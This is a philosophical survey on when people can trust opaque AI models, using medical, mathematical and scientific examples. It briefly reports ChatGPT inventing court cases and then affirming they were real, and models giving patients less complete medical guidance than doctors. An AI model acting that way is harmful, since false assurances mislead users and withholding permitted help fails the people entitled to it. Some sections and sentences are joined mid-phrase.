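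Most patients and police officers could not carry out any of Durán and Formanek's four kinds of check. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose that independent certifiers assess the system, its users' training and how well the users and the system work together. Other people can then rely on the certificate, provided the certifiers face public scrutiny.

Certifiers would need more than test results. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give them a construction model, which describes the main design choices, the parts of the system and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them. This falls well short of full transparency, but it helps certifiers work out where errors are likely. For example, certifiers who did not know that all the heart model's training traces came from adults might not think to test it on children.

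## The dispute over whether a model can be trusted as an expert is

A certificate might give the patient good grounds for relying on the heart model, but she both relies on her doctor and trusts him. Philosophers disagree about whether a model could take the doctor's place in Hardwig's formula, as the source whose good reasons give a novice a reason to believe. Some think we should trust only those who can answer for what they say. Others think a source need only be better placed than we are to get the answer right, as some models already seem to be.

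### Someone who can answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that no current theory of trust in science can accommodate the way scientists now depend on models. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she finds widely accepted among philosophers of science. Like Hardwig, its supporters hold that researchers have to trust colleagues whose work they cannot check. They also have to trust these colleagues' value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases. Peer review and good records reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, because someone has to trust the reviewers too.

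Ordinary instruments fit this picture, much as a bridge does. A cardiologist may have no idea how the amplifier in a heart monitor works, but she can trust an engineer who does and who can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that an essentially opaque model is different:

1. Scientists may depend on work they cannot check only if they can trust someone to answer for it.
2. To answer fully for a result, a person must understand the process that produced it.
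3. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque model produces its results.
4. Scientists who depend on such a result therefore have nobody to trust for it.

The heart model's engineers can take responsibility for the data they chose and the tests they ran, but not for how the model reached a score of 0.9. Koskinen calls such a model a quasi-agent. Scientists depend on it in a way they once depended only on people, but it cannot take responsibility for anything.

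Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a model might together form a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers accept this for other instruments, provided the person would notice and respond if the instrument failed. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks this monitoring is unnecessary, since people don't monitor their own memories either. But historians don't accept a recollection as proof just because someone has it. In science, a claim needs a justification that other people can examine, however its author came to think of it, and an opaque model may not provide one.

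Koskinen exempts models that only suggest hypotheses. If a model proposes a drug and researchers then test it without the model, they can answer for the result themselves.

Koskinen's second premise is probably too strong. Doctors took responsibility for prescribing aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and a hospital can similarly take responsibility for its decision to use a model by testing it, watching for errors and compensating patients who are harmed. This is less than the full, informed responsibility she has in mind, but the patient may not need more. Koskinen concludes only that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of this kind of science, not that scientists should stop doing it.

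Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object on different grounds to treating a model as an expert. Some scholars have suggested that a sufficiently accurate model has expertise and authority over people, who would then be obliged to rely on its predictions. Ferrario and his colleagues answer with virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the person who has it. They argue that an expert must have intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that models lack, however accurate their predictions. The University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics (IBME), in its notice *New Publication*, says they conclude that AI can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts".

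They do think that a person who successfully makes a model part of her own work can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The patient should then ask whether to trust the cardiologist and the model together. This makes sense if the cardiologist knows which traces the model handles badly and looks at those herself. If she only reads out the score, she adds little. Koskinen's worry also applies to the hybrid, because the cardiologist still cannot explain what the model did.

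Kerasidou and Kerasidou compare models with doctors. They adopt the view that doctors get their authority from the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method.

### Being better placed to know

The usual definition of an epistemic authority seems to exclude models. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that an epistemic authority is someone who can inform us by testimony because she has superior knowledge or ability. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states.

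In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald responds by revising the definition of authority. Bell reports that Hauswald begins with deference, the attitude people usually take towards authorities, and finds that people already defer to some things other than AI that give no testimony or have no beliefs. If deferring to them can make sense, then authority does not require a mind like ours, and a model can be an authority in the same sense as a doctor.

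Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also thinks that some models may qualify. He uses a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which has three main parts:

- The authority is in a substantially better position than the other person to reach some goal, such as true beliefs about heart rhythms.
- Because of this, it is able and prepared to help her reach that goal.
- She correctly believes that it is.

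Authority in this sense, unlike expertise, is relative to the other person. A medical student could be an authority for a patient but not for a cardiologist. Lange argues that some systems already give reliable advice and outperform specialists in narrow fields. He adds that the gap between such a system and its user resembles that between an expert and a layperson, who often cannot follow the expert's reasoning either. "Prepared to help" is an awkward phrase for a program, but we could take it to mean that its makers designed it to answer such questions.

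Separating authority from expertise in this way weakens the objection that models lack understanding. In their conference paper *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison between AI and experts against a recent attack by Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. If so, the comparison would survive even if Ferrario and his colleagues are right that models lack understanding. Ferrario and his colleagues also allow models a weak kind of authority, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

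Bell doubts that revising definitions achieves much. If two models interpret the same trace differently, calling both of them authorities will not help the patient decide which to believe. He suggests reasoning by analogy, as scientists do, by treating a model as if it were a human witness and checking whether the two are alike in the ways that matter to the question. Conclusions about track records should carry over to models, because we can count a model's past mistakes much as we count a doctor's, but conclusions about sincerity should not if the model has no intentions to conceal.

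The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Hauswald and Lange ask whether the patient has a reason to believe the diagnosis, and the heart model could give her one even though it cannot have obligations to her. Koskinen asks who is accountable for the diagnosis. If it is wrong, the patient can blame the doctor who used the model or the hospital that bought it, but blaming the model would be pointless.

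### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but argues that this requires a new kind of justification. He compares it with our reasons for relying on three familiar sources.

Some instruments work by a physical process in which the thing being measured causes the reading. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. For example, Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain how lenses bend light. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but the computer only does the arithmetic, and no law of nature connects a dangerous heart rhythm to the label the network gives it.

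A computer simulation is based on theory, and scientists trust it because they know which equations it solves, why its method of solving them works, and when that method fails. The heart model's engineers do not know what principles its calculations rely on, so they cannot judge where those principles stop applying.

Duede, following Hardwig, holds that a chain of trust in experts must end with someone who has the evidence. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it, but only because someone can check the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its answers, but nobody can evaluate them. Engineers can change parts of a trace, see how the score changes, and then guess what the model was responding to. A scientist assessing a colleague's argument doesn't have to guess what it is from her answers to other questions.

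Duede therefore puts models in a category of their own and expects much of the justification to come from new methods that study them by observation and experiment. Majszak and Sartori reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be a new example.

The telescope example weakens Duede's position. Galileo's lenses were opaque to him in the relevant sense, yet he could rely on them because he could find out by trial when they worked. Duede thinks we learn less from trials of a model, since rare cases come up often in the real world and models that score equally well on a test may behave differently afterwards. But this objection depends on how much we can learn from tests. If we could learn more, we might rely on the heart model much as Galileo relied on his telescope, whatever category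 the model belongs to.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Even if the doctor accepts the heart model as an authority on traces, he still has to decide what to do with his own opinion when it differs from the model's output. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should preempt a person's own reasons, meaning it should replace them rather than add to them. Lange calls the corresponding view of models AI preemptionism.

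The main argument for trusting a model as an expert is based on its track record. If the model is right more often than the doctor, the doctor will do best by always adopting its answer, because whenever he overrides it with his own reading, he risks replacing a better answer with a worse one. *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, a chapter on distrust of experts, makes a more general case against relying on one's own judgement. It attributes this distrust partly to two ideals inherited from the Enlightenment, that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction and that every rational person's judgement counts.

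Lange sets out three standard objections to preemption and argues that each is stronger against models:

- An authority may overlook something that the other person knows. Users may wrongly assume that a model with an impressive record has already taken it into account.
- People may defer to the wrong authority and become unable to correct the mistake. A bad human authority may eventually contradict himself or break the rules of his field, but Lange thinks that models lack such clear signs of failure.
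- People who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis has a conclusion but no longer has any medical grounds for it.

The point about signs of failure applies better to the heart model, which outputs only a score, than to chatbots, which can contradict themselves within a single conversation. Lange instead favors a total evidence view, in which people treat the model's answer as a strong reason and weigh it together with their own reasons.

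### When a doctor and a model disagree

A numerical example shows what each approach gains and loses. Suppose that dangerous and harmless rhythms are equally common among the patients tested, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that the model reads 95% of each kind correctly, the doctor reads 80%, and their readings are independent given the true kind of rhythm.

The model classifies the patient's extra beats as harmless, and the doctor thinks they are dangerous. The model's answer multiplies the odds that they are harmless by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The doctor's answer divides those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4:

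odds that the beats are harmless = 1 × 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75

The probability that the model is right is 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 83%. We can get the same answer by counting what would happen with 1,000 patients:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 760 | 190 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 10 |

The two disagree about 230 patients, and the model is right about 190 of them. They agree about another 770 and are right about 760 of those, or 99%.

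A doctor who always deferred to the model would be right about 950 of the 1,000. So would a doctor who weighed both readings, because the model's 19 always outweighs his own 4. The track-record argument is therefore correct about which answer to choose in this case. But the doctor who defers is 95% confident about every patient, when he should be 99% confident about some and 83% confident about others. He can't identify the patients who need another test because a 17% chance of a dangerous rhythm is far too high to send them home.

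The result depends on whether the two readings are independent. Suppose the model learned from cardiologists who trained as this doctor did, and he shares 40 of its 50 mistakes. They then disagree about only 170 patients, and the model is right about 160 of those, or 94%. His disagreement gives much less reason to doubt the model, and his agreement hardly confirms it, since the two are right only 95% of the time when they agree. But if the readings are independent, and two more doctors of the same accuracy also think the beats are dangerous, the odds that the model is right fall to 19 ÷ 64, or about a 23% chance.

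Suppose that only one doctor has read the trace, and the patient tells him that she fainted on the stairs yesterday. The model received only voltages. Assume that a faint like this is ten times as likely with a dangerous rhythm as with a harmless one, and that it is independent of both readings given the type of rhythm. The odds that the beats are harmless then fall from 4.75 to 0.475, a probability of about 32%. The doctor is now more likely to be right than the model, even though the faint is not evidence against the model's general accuracy. If the faint were only twice as likely with a dangerous rhythm, the model would still have a 70% chance of being right, so knowing a relevant fact that the model lacks does not always justify overruling it.

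Other facts would affect how much the doctor could trust the model. If the patient had a pacemaker and nobody had tested the model on people with pacemakers, its 95% record would be weak evidence about her case. If he ignored its answer and relied only on his own reading, the chance that the beats were harmless would be 20%.

A doctor who lets a model's judgment replace their own may still need to consider how common a disease is. Suppose that only one patient in 20 has a dangerous heart rhythm, the model reports one, and the doctor disagrees. The prior odds are 1 to 19. The model's report multiplies them by 19 and the doctor's reading divides them by 4, which leaves a 20% chance that the model is right. The model may still be right about 95% of patients overall, because most of them are healthy and it usually classifies them correctly.

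### When to withhold deference

Lange's rule is that a user should defer to a recognized authority by default but withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
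4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The pacemaker falls under the condition about domains, and the faint is an independent reason that the model did not account for. The doctor's disagreement alone probably does not count as that of a comparably reliable authority, because he makes four times as many mistakes as the model. The rule would then require him to defer, without requiring his confidence to drop from 95% to 83%. This is odd for a view that people should weigh all their evidence. The rule is better seen as a practical guide for people who cannot calculate odds, and a careful doctor would still order another test.

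It is also easier to apply to some systems than to others. Users know that the heart model received only voltages, but they may have no idea what information went into a chatbot's training. A doctor who overrates his own judgement may also find a reason to overrule the model in almost every case, and lose the benefit of its accuracy.

Lange thinks his view has further advantages. Doctors keep practising their skills because they must watch for exceptions, and hospitals have a reason to keep people involved that does not depend on ethics or politics. Under it, patients who mistrust an untested system are also reasonable. He expects few current systems to meet the requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Rigorously tested systems for reading medical images come closest.

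### Standards proposed in 2026

Two recent papers try to specify what an AI system would have to do to deserve this kind of deference. Both judge a system by how it behaves, without first settling whether models have beliefs.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, write from Google about systems that pursue knowledge with little human supervision and change what other people come to know. They propose three standards:

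- **Competence.** Developers and evaluators should agree on thresholds for each field before wide deployment. A system should reliably separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its information up to date. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also revise related claims about the Church's views.
- **Falsifiability.** A system should present its claims so that people can prove them wrong. On request, it should supply the evidence and the tools it used, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
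- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** A system should avoid false statements, be accurate about the limits of its knowledge, and look for evidence that might change its conclusions.

These resemble Hardwig's requirements that an expert be competent, honest and aware of her own limits. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current systems often fall short, particularly by being overconfident. They also want agents to carry secure credentials that could identify each agent's owner or developer and the model's version and main training data. The credentials would give an injured patient someone to complain to, but they would not satisfy Koskinen, because the owner still could not explain the model's answer.

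Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask instead whether a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer. They set three requirements, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. The system must make its limits clear and tell the user what to do about them (humility). The user must be able in practice to inspect and challenge the answer (access). The system must also not discount what people know or need because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice).

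Their examples show how these failures differ. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two American lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues call this a failure of humility, and note that a warning on the first answer would not have helped if the system had dropped it on the second. Legal research tools that cite real sources can fail on access. In one evaluation, such tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and some cited real sources that did not support the claim, which a lawyer cannot detect just by checking that the source exists.

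IatroBench, a set of medical test cases, presented the same 22 clinical situations to five models, sometimes as a patient's question and sometimes as a doctor's. The models gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from a doctor. In one case, a supposed psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem got only a referral. A developer might defend some difference because doctors can use dangerous information more safely, but the test cases included patients who had already tried the ordinary routes to care or could not use them.

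A more cautious system is not always more useful. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system for policy advice that answers from a specific collection of reports. With about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was insufficient.

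Karnatak and colleagues do not say how much humility or access is enough, and leave that to judgement and further testing in each setting. Requiring all three conditions could also rule out very accurate models. The heart model gives the patient a bare score that she has no practical way to inspect or challenge, so it would probably fail on access even if it were right 99.9% of the time. Durán and Formanek would say she could still be justified in believing the score. Her doctor could meet the access requirement on her behalf by comparing the score with the trace, but only if he can read traces well enough to notice when the model is wrong.

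## The view that answers, not models, should be checked

A doctor who reads heart traces well may not need to know anything about the heart model, because he can check its diagnosis by looking for the extra beats in the trace. Some philosophers recommend the same approach to opaque models in science. In their view, a model may suggest a claim by any process, provided that somebody then establishes the claim without relying on the model.

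### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022) asks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* why philosophers are so pessimistic about opaque models when scientists keep making breakthroughs with them. He thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to how scientists use the models. His argument relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of later experiments, so they don't need to know whether dreams are reliable.

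Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot here is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians describe knots by quantities that such deformations do not change. Some of these are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected, but they had no evidence for it. In 2021, a team looked for a connection with the help of a neural network:

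1. They trained the network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there was probably something to find.
2. They measured how much the predictions depended on each geometric quantity, and three stood out.
3. They combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature.
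4. They constructed knots that violated the guess, and revised it.
5. They proved the revised version.

The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K in a large class called hyperbolic knots:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) ÷ inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj measures roughly how narrow the surrounding space is at its tightest point. Twice the signature can therefore differ from the slope only by a limited amount. Anyone who follows the proof can accept this without knowing that the network existed. The network's 78% only gave the team a reason to spend time on the idea.

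One could object that the team had to interpret the network in step 2. Duede replies that the team examined only the network's inputs, which they already understood, and that they could have found the same three quantities by trying different combinations.

His other example, predicting earthquake aftershocks, does not end in a proof. A network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, previously considered irrelevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. A theory that includes these quantities still has to fit the laws of physics and predict aftershocks well. Discovery and justification are harder to separate here than in the knot example, because a quirk in the earthquake records could distort both the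 network's predictions and any tests of the new theory that use those records.

Duede limits his argument to models that suggest ideas. If people treat a model's output as a finding in its own right, or base a medical decision on it, he thinks the model's opacity matters again and only transparency could currently justify believing the output. Durán and Formanek would reject the claim about transparency, since they think other evidence of reliability can be enough.

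### How a computer can check a proof

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to judge independently of its author, because it is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. But a proof may be too long for anyone to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

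The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted this result were changing what they meant by a proof. Mathematicians could survey earlier proofs from beginning to end, but this one depended partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept theorems because a brilliant colleague, Simon, says he has proved them. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, and such an appeal puts the mathematician in the position of Hardwig's novice.

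Proof assistants address much of this worry by reducing the amount of software that people have to trust. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant called Coq could check in full. Many mathematicians now use another proof assistant, Lean.

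A simple theorem shows how this works. Let us define a whole number n as even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. The theorem is that if m and n are even, so is m + n. The proof is short:

- Since m is even, m = a + a for some a.
- Since n is even, n = b + b for some b.
- So m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), and a + b is the k that the definition requires.

Lean converts the proof into a long expression that records the rule or earlier theorem that justifies each step. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows the rules and that the expression proves exactly the stated theorem. If the author had offered a + 1 instead of a + b, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

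The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether it was proposed by a student, a search program or a language model with a trillion parameters. People still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and a few basic axioms. But the kernel is only a few thousand lines long, so specialists can read it, and some have written independent versions to recheck its results. The kernel needs only the finished proof, whereas engineers who want to prove something about a neural network have to analyse the network itself.

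Readers should also search the Lean code for the word "sorry", which authors can put in place of a step they have not proved. Quartz (2026) reports that none remained in the code for ten proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of those proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, although a model generated the arguments. Koskinen holds that nobody can fully answer for a result without understanding the process that produced it. That seems wrong for proofs like these, because the company can defend each theorem by pointing to its proof, however the model found it.

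### Whether the theorem says what people meant

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. An author who forgets this may prove something about a different operation from the one she intended. Definitions can also be too narrow. It is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Likewise, if an author mistakenly writes a complicated definition that nothing satisfies, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all the things that satisfy it.

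A mathematician therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are often much shorter than the proof. She may also need to compare the formal proof with the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a formal proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, a mathematician who read the paper to understand the verified proof would have been reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

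### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company included Lean proofs for many of them.

Most of the work had no formal proof, though counts of the proofs differ. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports formal proofs for about 42% of the main results, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports them for 162 manuscripts, or 22%. These may be nearly the same proofs, since 42% of 372 groups is about 156 and one group can include several manuscripts.

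OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company told reporters it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

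Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The failures don't affect the validity of a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter a great deal for the other proofs, because a reader who has not checked a proof can judge it only by how often the model's proofs are right.

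Sutherland also points out that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm how the model produced the results. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. A correct proof, though good evidence for its theorem, is very weak evidence about how much help the model had.

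Experts have also had trouble reading the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as junk, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems.

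A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's October proofs simplified his research. It concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes him as doubting that anyone understands the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that nobody has verified it yet. If Kim builds on the proof and it is wrong, his results could fail too, as the two dependent manuscripts did.

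In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and published the proof in Lean. Vedomosti reported on 28 November that experts were still assessing it, though some members of the Lean community were already fully confident. 72news.ru reported that researchers had verified it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London insists that mathematicians need to know why a result is true, not only that it is true. A checked proof does not tell them why, but it does give them a good reason to believe the theorem while they look for an explanation.

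People can check a proof only if they can see it. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. For now, everyone else has to decide whether to believe the company, and later whether to believe the committee.

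### When checking costs more than producing

Formally checking a proof can take less time than finding it. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to write and verify the solution in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still requires a long review by people.

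Without formal proofs, checking a result can take much longer than producing it. At three hours each, ignoring failed attempts, the model could produce 372 results one after another in less than seven weeks. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each one would take more than 14 years. Specialists must also decide what is worth checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. The amount of work to check is probably growing elsewhere too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though part of the rise may be due to authors being more willing to admit it.

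Most research has nothing like Lean's kernel. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results, which a busy novice could easily have accepted. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that finished, working code can still leave the hardest judgement to someone who already knows the subject.

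Hospitals have the same problem with the heart model, even when a cardiologist can check any single answer. Suppose that it reads 2,000 traces, that one in 20 shows a dangerous rhythm, and that it gets 95% of each kind right:

| | Dangerous rhythm | Harmless rhythm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports danger | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Model reports no danger | 5 | 1,805 | 1,810 |

A cardiologist can weed out the false alarms by reading the 190 traces that the model flagged. She would have to read the other 1,810 to find the five patients it wrongly cleared, and then the model would have saved her no work. If she reads only the 190, she relies on the model for the rest, so checking its answers does not remove the need to know how reliable it is.

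### When nobody can check in time

Some answers can't be checked before someone has to act on them. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die within a year without surgery, no second test can show whether she would, and she has to decide now. If she has the operation and survives, nobody will know whether the prediction was right, because it was about what would happen without surgery.

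Waiting for the outcome does not always show whether an answer was right either. Suppose the model gives her a 10% chance of dying within a year, she declines the operation, and she lives. Her survival is compatible with a risk of 10%, but also with a risk of 1% or 40%. Doctors can test such forecasts only across a group of patients. If the model gave 1,000 untreated patients a 10% risk and about 100 of them died, its forecasts were about right on average. That result is evidence about the model rather than about her, and it helps her only if she resembles those patients.

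## Whether a good test record carries over to new cases

Suppose the makers of the heart model test it on 1,000 traces that were not in its training data, and it reads every one correctly. This excellent record does not show that the model never makes mistakes, because a model that misreads one trace in 10,000 would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

### How much a finite record can prove

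Let p be the model's chance of misreading a trace. If the traces are independent, its chance of reading n of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. We can then ask how large p would have to be for a perfect record to happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

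p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 traces it gives a limit of 0.3%. A model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. One mistake in the 1,000 traces would raise the limit to about 0.47%. To lower the limit to one error in a million, the makers would need about three million traces without a mistake.

The limit is much looser for rare but serious errors. If one trace in 20 shows a dangerous rhythm, the 1,000 traces include only 50 dangerous ones, so the limit is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A model with a perfect record might still miss about one dangerous rhythm in 17. In an earlier example, a doctor could skip a follow-up test only if the chance of a deadly rhythm was below 1 in 2,000. To show that the model meets that standard, the makers would have to follow about 6,000 patients it had cleared and find no deadly rhythms.

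The makers can also spoil a test by using it to choose a model. Suppose they test 100 models, all of which guess at random, on the same 100 traces, half of them dangerous. Each model should get about 50 right, but there is an 83% chance that the best one gets at least 61. If the makers pick that model and report its score, the result is due to luck. Grote, Genin and Sullivan conclude in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that developers can use a test set only once. Success on the training data is even weaker evidence, because a deep network can fit pure noise very well and then fail on new cases.

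All these calculations assume that the test traces and the future traces are random draws from the same population. The makers cannot use the calculations to check whether that is true.

### How new cases can differ from old ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Sometimes the world changes, as when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms stopped being good signs of infection. People can also cause the shift by using the model. Forecasts of an epidemic influence when governments end lockdowns, which changes the epidemic, and sending asthmatics home on the pneumonia network's advice would have changed who died. Someone may also alter the inputs on purpose, since changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network badly wrong.

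A model may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detects COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Its training images of infected and uninfected patients came from two collections, which differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use that space. The test images came from the same two collections, so the shortcut raised the test score too, but it would not help in a hospital that positioned all its patients the same way.

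Shortcuts can be hard to recognise even when someone looks for them. A network that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them was obviously using the wrong feature, but Grote and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know enough about the underlying causes to say whether a pattern is accidental. For example, a cardiologist might be unsure whether a faint ripple in a trace comes from the heart or from the monitor.

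### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a model may not be safe even if its data contain no misleading shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on a test from the same population as the training data. Which of these models it produces is then more or less arbitrary.

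Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows each day at a rate of about:

β − 1 ÷ D

Suppose the early data show growth of 0.1 a day. That fits a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.6 and D = 2 equally well. In the standard equations for such an epidemic, about 15% of the population would be ill at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two, but more data from the early weeks would not.

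D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real networks. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the models' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The models that did slightly better on the standard test were not noticeably better on the pixelated one, so the standard score didn't help in choosing a model for pixelated pictures.

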